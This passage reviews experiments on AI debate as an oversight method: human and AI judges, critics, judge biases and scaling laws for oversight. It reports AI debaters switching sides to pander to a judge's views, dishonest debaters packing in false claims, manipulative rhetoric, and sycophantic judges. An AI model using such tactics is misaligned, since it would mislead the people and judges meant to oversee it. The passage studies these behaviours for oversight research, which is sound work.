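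Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to what a debater could gain by trying out several versions on AI judges and showing people one that worked. They don't measure how much jargon or long-windedness would help in an ordinary debate.

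Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used the manipulative style. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the technique may have helped them resist it, but they answered after giving their verdicts, and people may be reluctant to call the side they have just chosen biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The first speaker therefore won about 60% of the verdicts in both cases, which suggests that going first helped. But each order was used for two different stories, and the culprit may have been easier to identify in one pair than in the other. Running every debate in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories.

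Across the four stories, judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Liu and colleagues didn't ask judges for their opinions before the debate, so the results don't show whether the debates helped or hurt. People who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence, such as the packed lunch, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help, but nobody has tested this here, and the people who noticed such evidence may have been better at solving mysteries anyway.

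### Why persuading someone is different from winning a debate

AI systems have become better than expert humans at changing people's opinions in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with someone who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the human persuaders did.

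The AI systems won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims a group of persuaders made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

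These results don't show that an AI debater could persuade a judge of any claim. Policy proposals have no correct answer, so a higher rating can't be counted as right or wrong. The persuader also had no opponent, which makes the conversation more like consultancy than debate. In a debate, the judge hears a persuasive case for each side, and the verdict depends on the difference between them. If two debaters could each move a listener by 13 points when arguing alone, their effects on a judge may cancel out, except for any advantage one of them gains from arguing for the truth.

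Word limits can also stop one debater from winning by saying more. Carro and colleagues gave both sides 100 words per turn. But a limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because refuting a false claim often takes more words than making one. A dishonest debater can use its 100 words to make five false claims, leaving its opponent room to answer only two or three. Judges who can't tell that the unanswered claims are false may count them in the dishonest debater's favour.

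The effects on opinion mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This would do little to help a developer who uses people as judges, because a verdict can enter the training data within minutes, and the model would not be affected if the judge later changed their mind.

### More accurate on average, and still open to manipulation

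A debate can make people more accurate on average even if rhetoric sways them. In the combined groups that read the technology debates, the true answer won 59% of the verdicts. Suppose that manipulative rhetoric would move those verdicts by 8.6 points, as it did in the detective debates. The two experiments used different material, so the numbers are only an illustration:

| Which debater uses the rhetoric | Share of verdicts for the true answer |
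|---|---|
| Neither | 59% |
| Only the honest one | 67% |
| Only the dishonest one | 50% |

If each debater is equally likely to be the one who uses the rhetoric, people's average accuracy stays at 59%, compared with 48% before the debates. An experimenter who looked only at that average would miss the rhetoric's effect. But if only dishonest debaters use it, accuracy drops to 50% and nearly all the benefit of the debate is lost.

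In these experiments, defending the true answer instead of the false one raised a debater's win rate by 18 percentage points, and adding the rhetoric raised it by about 9. A system that can choose its answer can gain from both, so training could make it both more truthful and more manipulative. A system that must defend an assigned side can't switch to the true answer, but it can still gain from better rhetoric. None of these debaters had been trained to persuade the judges they faced, so rhetoric could have a larger effect after such training.

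The average also doesn't show what happens on questions that most people start out getting wrong. After the technology debates, judges with a true general belief were right 70% of the time and those with a false one 44% of the time. At those rates, the true answer gets most of the verdicts only if fewer than about 78% of the judges begin with the false belief. That threshold is uncertain because each group had fewer than 50 people. But on a question where nearly everyone shares the misconception, the false answer would win more often, and so receive more reward, even though the debates had corrected more people than they misled.

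## When a weaker AI judge gains from hearing a critic

In early experiments, AI judges gained a lot from debate when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 48% of the time without help, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate, while a judge that could read the story was right about 93% of the time. Much of the gain came from verified quotations. Judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, and better when debaters could quote but not argue. The gain disappeared when everyone had the same information. On nine of ten sets of questions, a GPT-4 judge did worse after a debate between copies of itself than it could do alone, and debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't help Claude 2, a weaker model.

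Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tested debate on nine tasks. In six of them, nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did a little better after hearing two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

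### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues made the second debater a critic. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic declares whether it agrees before either argues. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends the same solution with no critic. In both versions, the judge sees the whole problem and the solution.

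The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Hidden tests determined whether a program was correct, and a puzzle answer had to match the target grid exactly. The team tested five pairs of models, and in each pair the debater solved more of the problems than the judge. The last column gives the gain from debate over consultancy in macro-F1 points, where one point is 0.01.

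| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

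The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The results in the last two rows are compatible with no effect, but the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about three to five points there.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong answers. False positives fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false negatives stayed about the same. A proposer's explanation makes a judge more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. When the answer is wrong, the critic can counter this effect with specific evidence, such as an input that makes the program fail or an example grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule.

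Debate led one judge to reject more wrong solutions and another to accept more correct ones. When Qwen3.5-35B saw the critic's opening as well as the solution, it accepted wrong solutions 35 percentage points less often and correct ones about 2 points more often. Claude Opus 4.5, judging on its own, rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. The critic's opening raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33 points, but also raised its acceptance of wrong ones by 8.5 points. A critic that always had to attack, like Bob, couldn't have told Opus that a solution was correct.

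### Why two of the pairs gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues measured how well each critic told correct solutions from wrong ones, and compared that with how well the judge did when it saw only the solution. In the three pairs where the judge gained from hearing the critic, the critic was clearly better. In the other two pairs, the gpt-oss critic did slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic did only 0.7 points better.

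A critic's skill at checking solutions helps a judge only if the judge is worse at checking them. Comparing how well a critic checks solutions with how well it produces them doesn't predict whether the judge gains. All the debater models were better at checking than at producing, solving 60–74% of problems but giving the right verdict on 76–91% of solutions. That includes the debaters in the two pairs that gained nothing.

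The judges also differed in how often they did their own checking after hearing a critic. Reviewers read samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself, for example by tracing a program on an input. In the three pairs that gained, judges did so in at least 88% of the debates reviewed. But gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of consultancies and only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. In debates, these two judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion as testimony. Their instructions had told them to work through an example, so such an instruction is evidently not enough to make a judge check for itself.

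Both conditions failed on both pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a poor critic would help one that does. Judges might check less because the critic has nothing useful to offer. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five pairs, not an established law. They add that both pairs tested on the harder task gained, which makes it hard to separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability.

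When debate worked, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. A developer could have used the critic's opinion as the verdict and got labels of about the same quality. A separate judge is still worth keeping because the critic may not always be honest. These critics weren't rewarded for misleading anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judges would have resisted a critic that was.

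The critics erred mostly by failing to object. The team ran a trial with mathematics problems but left it out of its results. In that trial, a proposer gave 300 as the answer to a problem about handing out sweets to 25 students, and the critic called the derivation sound, but the official answer was different. The proposer and critic were copies of one model, so their agreement was weak evidence for the judge.

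### A better judge needs the critic less

To see how much the result depended on the judge, Elasky and colleagues reused the transcripts of the programming debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, but replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B. They also tried both judges with simpler instructions on the same transcripts.

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain in points |
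|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Scores after debate hardly vary between judges or prompts, so nearly all the variation in the gain comes from how well the judge does without a critic. A weak judge or a badly worded prompt can therefore make debate look more valuable than it is. Someone who already has access to Qwen3.5-122B could get most of the benefit by using it as the judge, without a critic.

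The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace an example before deciding. They were meant to encourage careful checking, but they lowered the smaller judge's scores in consultancy. The team also looked at debates in which the judge accepted a solution after the critic's opening but rejected it after the full debate, even though both debaters said it was correct. The judge had often invented a counterexample and made an arithmetic mistake while working through it. Checking helps only if the judge can do it accurately. Simpler instructions aren't always better, though. They lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because the model more often gave its verdict in a format the software couldn't read.

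### One criticism was enough

The gain from debate came almost entirely from the critic's first message. For the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with or without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues (2024) likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the weaker judges became less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds.

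These results don't necessarily conflict with the theory of debate, in which each round narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it. The debaters in these experiments didn't have to narrow the dispute and could repeat themselves or bring up new points. A failing input also needs little further argument, because the judge can trace the program on it straight away. Later rounds might matter more for a claim that takes several steps to refute, or in training, where a debater could learn to use them.

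A cheaper procedure therefore does just as well on these tasks: one model writes a solution, another criticises it once, and the judge decides. When the team added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution, instead of a critic, the larger Qwen judge showed no significant improvement and the smaller one scored 5.6 points lower.

### Judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on the same kind of debate that had helped human judges, about unfamiliar technologies. The debaters were again copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with assigned sides, so neither could concede. The table shows the results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

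| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Each judge gave about 200 verdicts, two for each pair of statements, so GPT-5.2's improvement amounts to about 11 extra correct verdicts. Gemma's fall was much larger. It began with a fair amount of relevant knowledge but did no better than chance after hearing a capable model argue for each side. Two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, though not significantly.

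Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with consultancy, where its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. For this judge, debate had no clear advantage over hearing only one side.

The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. This refers to how their accuracy changed, and Claude Sonnet 4 was still more accurate than people after the debates, despite its decline. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 58% for people. A developer who needed verdicts on these claims would do better with the AI judge, but its advantage probably comes from facts in its training data and would shrink on questions where it has no such knowledge.

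### Why implanted beliefs are hard to interpret

To imitate people's general beliefs about each technology, Carro and colleagues wrote a belief into the AI judge's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Half the judges received a true belief and half a false one. For the small open models, the researchers also tried adding a personal profile, and tried pushing the model toward one belief by directly changing its internal activity.

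The instructions had a strong effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement 91% of the time with a true belief and 13% of the time with a false one. After the debate, its accuracy rose to 93% with a true belief and fell to 8% with a false one. With a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

The AI judge's false belief was probably more like a role than a conviction, since Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time when nobody told it what to believe. The prompt told judges to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find these instructions contradictory. A judge that keeps giving the wrong answer could be unpersuaded or staying in character, so its wrong answers aren't enough to conclude that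 debate can't correct an AI judge's misconceptions.

People with false beliefs had improved after such debates, but nobody had asked them to role-play. The AI judges without implanted beliefs are a better guide to how AI models respond to debate, although they knew far more than the people did at the start.

### How oversight changes as the gap widens

A supervisor may eventually have to judge systems much further ahead of it than in any of these pairs. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what would happen by treating oversight as a game and rating the players with the Elo system from chess. If the judge has rating $E_J$ and the debaters have rating $E_D$, the judge's chance of reaching the right verdict is

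$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_D-E_J)/400}}.$$

A judge has a 50% chance of success when the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when rated 400 points lower. These ratings measure skill at the game. The researchers rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, and plotted both ratings against the model's general ability. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

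On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, more capable models earned higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters, so more capable debaters misled judges no more often than less capable ones. This is encouraging, but more capable judges would also know more of the answers without a debate, so their higher ratings aren't necessarily due to skill at judging arguments.

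The researchers then used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games. These games involved finding the killer in the party game Mafia, spotting deliberately hidden flaws in code, and stopping an AI system from escaping in a role-play.

Debate scores far higher than the other games because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while a random player almost never wins them. At this gap, a debate raises the judge's accuracy less than two percentage points above guessing. For even stronger systems, the estimates for debate approach 50%.

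These estimates are extrapolations from models only about 270 points apart, and the debate trends rest on 20 questions from each of four sets. The estimates assume that the trends continue in a straight line, and they allow for oversight in stages, with each trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one. Still, they suggest that a protocol that works for neighbouring models, such as Opus 4.5 and 4.6, may not work across a much larger gap.

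### What explains the conflicting results

A judge's prior knowledge explains some of the disagreement. In the hidden-text experiment, accuracy could rise from 48% to about 93%, and debate closed roughly 60% of that gap. Judges that started at 85% to 93% on the technology claims could gain much less and lose more. But prior knowledge doesn't explain why the two Qwen pairs differed. Both judges scored about 0.69 after consultancy on the same programming problems, yet debate added 14 points for one and nothing for the other.

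Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debater is neither very small nor very large. This would fit the 2024 results for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they propose that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to benefit. However, GPT-5.2 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4, and it did benefit. The first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair are also hard to reconcile with this idea, because in both pairs the debater solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the judge, but only the Qwen judge benefited. The gap in general ability seems to matter less than the gap in skill at checking the answers under dispute.

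An objection is also stronger evidence of a mistake when the critic was free to agree than when it was assigned to object. This could help explain why critics that were free to agree improved verdicts on programs and puzzles, while debates with assigned sides had mixed results. But assigned sides still led to large gains when debaters could provide verified quotations. None of these experiments gave the same judge both kinds of critic.

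Letting the AI choose which answer to defend also changes how debate compares with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when a consultant chose its own answer, judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent challenged that answer, judges were much better at noticing errors but somewhat more likely to reject correct answers. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 85 times in 100, and after consultancy a judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. After debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls from 78% to 75.5%, but the share of wrong answers among those it accepts also falls, from 15% to 10%. Consultancy therefore looks better on accuracy alone, even though training on the judge's decisions would reward wrong answers less often with debate.

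The best candidate explanation for the remaining differences is whether the judge can check what it hears, but the evidence is mixed. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or did harm. They suspected that weak judges' own reasoning led them to ignore better reasoning from the debaters. In the 2026 experiment, however, the judges that gained were those that worked things out for themselves. These judges were much more capable, which may be why their reasoning helped. One could test the role of checking directly by keeping the critic fixed and letting the judge run the critic's counterexample as code. If gpt-oss-20B still gained nothing, poor checking couldn't be the whole explanation.

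Lack of practice may also hold judges back, since developers mostly train models to answer questions themselves. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* offers some support for this. Training GPT-3.5 on the correct verdicts from 569 transcripts of human debates made it a better judge, about as good as the stronger Claude 2.1. It became a worse judge when trained to imitate human judges' written reasoning.

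Some poor results for debate come from faulty answer keys. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, the collection of programming problems with many faulty tests, Elasky and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the solution. They traced the difference to the faulty tests and to unclear problem descriptions.

Elasky and colleagues recommend that a developer deciding whether to add a critic first measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. Both tests need questions with known answers that resemble the intended task. A developer who upgrades the judge has to repeat both tests, because the critic's advantage may have disappeared.

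## How style, order and persuasive argument shift an AI judge

An AI judge that can check an argument may still give the wrong verdict because of irrelevant factors, such as the arguments' formatting, length and order, and which model wrote them. These factors affect verdicts even when nobody has trained a debater to exploit them.

### Changing one thing at a time

To isolate a bias, an experimenter keeps the content fixed, changes one feature and counts the verdicts that change. For example, the judge might compare two versions of the same answer, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call a tie or choose each version equally often. The bias score is

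$$b=P(\text{prefers the version with the feature})-P(\text{prefers the version without it}),$$

which runs from −1 to 1. In an invented example, a judge who chooses the formatted version in 70 of 100 pairs, the plain one in 10 and a tie in 20 has a score of 0.6.

A score of 0 doesn't always mean the feature has no effect. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of arguments in both orders. In 20 pairs it chooses whichever argument comes first, and in another 20 whichever comes second. Its position bias is 0, yet order changes its verdict on 40% of the pairs. Experimenters therefore also need the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change. They should compare it with the flip rate when the same prompt is repeated unchanged, because AI models can answer the same prompt differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats position flips and accuracy as separate measures, since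 a judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Formatting and length

Soumik tested five judges on such pairs between April and June 2025. The style pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. Each judge saw these pairs in both orders. The length pairs had an answer of about 64 words and an expanded version of about 178 words with no new facts. In another 25 pairs, the longer answer was better because the shorter one was the same text cut to about 40% of its length.

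| Judge | Style bias (positive favours Markdown) | Length bias (positive favours longer) | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Three judges preferred padded answers. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward shorter ones, but across 50 pairs it chose the short version only six more times than the long one. Claude and GPT-4o still chose the longer answer when it was more complete, so they seem to have responded to the content of the extra words.

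A preference for Markdown may be reasonable, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 style pairs. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, while the other four AI judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed on only about half the pairs.

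The preference for Markdown was also strongest for technical answers, where layout probably helps most. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown in every mathematics comparison, but Claude showed no preference in creative writing. But bullet points shouldn't sway a judge deciding whether a proof is correct. Soumik recommends putting answers in the same format before judging them, which is easy to do with the two sides of a debate.

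### The order of the arguments

Soumik measured position bias by showing judges two identical answers and found a bias of at most 0.04 in any model. This test is easy because a judge can see that the answers are the same and call a tie. Soumik also had the judges compare 400 pairs of different answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. This raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the judge. Some verdicts may have differed because of random variation between runs, but order probably mattered more than the test with identical answers showed.

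Order had a larger effect in difficult court cases. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 AI judges the facts of a case and an argument for each party. Some judges were the same model with more or less reasoning. Reversing the order of the arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Most judges had no consistent preference for either position, but three significantly favoured the party that came first and five the party that came second. Without arguments, the judges gave their usual answer 71% to 97% of the time, so random variation explains only part of the effect.

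Speaking second can also give a debater a real advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in every pairing of models but one. (Human judges of the detective-story debates seemed to lean toward the first speaker.)

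The judge may have preferred whatever it read last, or the second debater's arguments may have been better, because it could answer the first one's latest argument and nobody could reply to its final speech. Swapping the speeches can't separate these explanations, because replies would then come before the points they answer. Swapping works when both debaters write at the same time, and Carro and colleagues (2025) did this in a second set of debates.

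### Judges that favour or reject their own writing

An AI judge may choose its own answer because it is biased or because the answer is better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions each, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

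Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. Self-preference is

$$\beta=\rho-\rho_{\text{null}},$$

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. The baseline, ρ_null, comes from pairs in which other models wrote both answers. The researchers designated one answer in each pair and counted how often the judge chose it both times. Subtracting the baseline allows for judges that are more or less consistent when the order changes.

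The last column of the table shows how often the judge recognised the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference | Recognised a clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.31 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.02 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.00 | 51% |
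| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.23 | 84% |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Some judges, such as LongCat and Claude, were good at recognising better answers but still weren't impartial. A judge with a score near zero can still be unreliable. Llama-3.2-3B did no better than guessing on the clear cases and almost never chose the same answer when their order was swapped.

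These scores depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal. If a judge's own answers have a real strength that both models missed, choosing them will look like self-preference. Three human experts grouped answers by quality for a set of deliberately difficult pairs, and their groupings agreed with the scores about 80% of the time on whether a pair was equal. Judges may also favor their own answers partly because the style is familiar. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that response style and the data from a judge's later training both influence self-preference and can help reduce it.

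A judge's self-preference gives neither side an advantage in a debate between two copies of one model. It matters more when the debaters are different models and one is related to the judge.

### When a better advocate should win

A verdict should depend on good arguments and not on formatting. In Scottish Legal News' *Study* of June 2026, Suttle says there would be no point in hearing the parties if a judge weren't open to persuasion. But Suttle also wants judges to decide on the law and the facts, without being swayed by an especially skilled advocate.

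Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeal cases in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI advocates of varying skill wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each party. Since experts had disagreed about these cases, the researchers didn't mark verdicts right or wrong. They assigned advocates to parties at random, so each advocate should win half the time if its skill makes no difference. For two advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n trials, the judge's persuadability is

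$$p=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}.$$

If one advocate wins 75% of the time, p is 0.25.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average across all pairs, depending on the judge, and 63% to 91% of the time in each judge's most lopsided pairing. When a party would win with either advocate, swapping the advocates gives each of them one win. A 91% win rate therefore means that swapping them would change which party wins in at least about 80% of cases.

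A low score can mean that the judge has formed its own view or that it can't tell the arguments apart. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis first had each judge decide the cases without any arguments. They then gave each judge the facts again with an argument for the party it had ruled against, but didn't mention its earlier decision.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
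|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

In the first column, GPT-5-nano appears as independent of the stronger advocates as Claude, but probably only because it couldn't tell which argument was stronger. It accepted most one-sided arguments, and reversing the order changed its verdicts slightly more often than if it had picked them at random.

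Claude changed its verdict in 55% of cases when the argument came as a user's reply to Claude's own earlier decision, compared with 11% when it didn't. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict less often when the argument came as a reply, in 11% of cases instead of 17%. If an experimenter asks an AI judge for its opinion before a debate, starting a new conversation for the final verdict may therefore change the results.

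A stronger advocate may win by raising a relevant point that the judge would have missed, or by making the same point sound more impressive. A good judge should respond only to the new point. To separate the two effects, Suttle and Lillis also ran the experiment with advocates who had a summary of the arguments from the real case. If stronger advocates had been winning only because they found better points, the summary should have removed most of their advantage. It reduced the advantage for 14 of the 20 judges, but the reduction was not statistically significant for any of them.

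The points mattered somewhat. An advocate with the summary beat a copy of itself without one in all eight comparisons, winning 51% to 68% of the time. But much of the stronger advocates' advantage seems to come from how they used or presented the points. Two law graduates also compared the advocates' arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are a weak standard for which arguments deserved to win.

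An experimenter who knows the right answer only needs to count the verdicts that move toward it and away from it, as in the debates about unfamiliar technologies. Giving both sides copies of the same model also removes differences in general skill. In court, however, the parties' advocates may differ greatly in skill, and a persuadable AI judge could favour whoever can afford the better lawyer or AI system. This would be unfair even if every argument that changed the judge's verdict were valid.

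### Debaters that adapt to the judge

A debater that is told its judge's opinions can choose the side the judge is likely to favour. Carro and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side each model took on their subjective questions. They then described a judge with opposing views and had the model choose which side to defend. In one case, the model had put duty above retribution, and the researchers described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

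The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely abandoned their own view when they knew nothing about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models more often in debate. Only the debaters received the description of the judge, and the real judge was told to be objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether pandering works. On a factual question, the same habit could lead a debater to defend the judge's misconception. Assigning the sides, or not telling the debaters about the judge, would prevent this.

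Carro and colleagues (2025) also found that winning arguments don't always look best individually. Debaters were more persuasive when defending their own view, but when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. Rewarding the quality of arguments may therefore encourage different behaviour from rewarding debate wins.

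### What corrections can and can't do

Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight possible corrections, using 400 pairs of answers that people had already judged. Agreement is the share of the AI judge's verdicts, including ties, that match the person's. The table shows three of the corrections. "Both orders" means judging each pair twice, once in each order, and calling a tie if the verdicts differ. "Reasoning" means comparing the answers step by step before deciding. The combined method uses both of these corrections and also has the judge score each answer on five criteria.

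| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. It made no clear difference to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik also reports Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

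$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person chose independently, each keeping their own overall mix of verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method, these are 71% and about 36%, so kappa is about 0.55. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Calling a tie when the two orders gave different verdicts helped partly because people had called 24% of these pairs ties. On LLMBar, a set of questions where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, this method turned correct verdicts into ties. It lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73% to 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 84% to 76%. A debate with one right answer is more like LLMBar, so a developer could still judge it in both orders but should treat a split verdict as a reason to look again,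 not as a tie. Reasoning was safer and raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

Higher agreement didn't always mean less bias. The combined method that helped Claude so much also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73 and turned its small preference for short answers into one for long answers. Reasoning alone reduced the style bias to 0.49. None of the corrections reduced length bias in every model.

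Yang and colleagues tried to correct self-preference in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. Each judge compared the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these was chosen. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%, with a 70% drop for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much smaller improvements for the other three. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made self-preference slightly worse, although a similar instruction had reduced style bias in Soumik's tests. Developers therefore need to test each correction on the specific judge and bias they want to fix.

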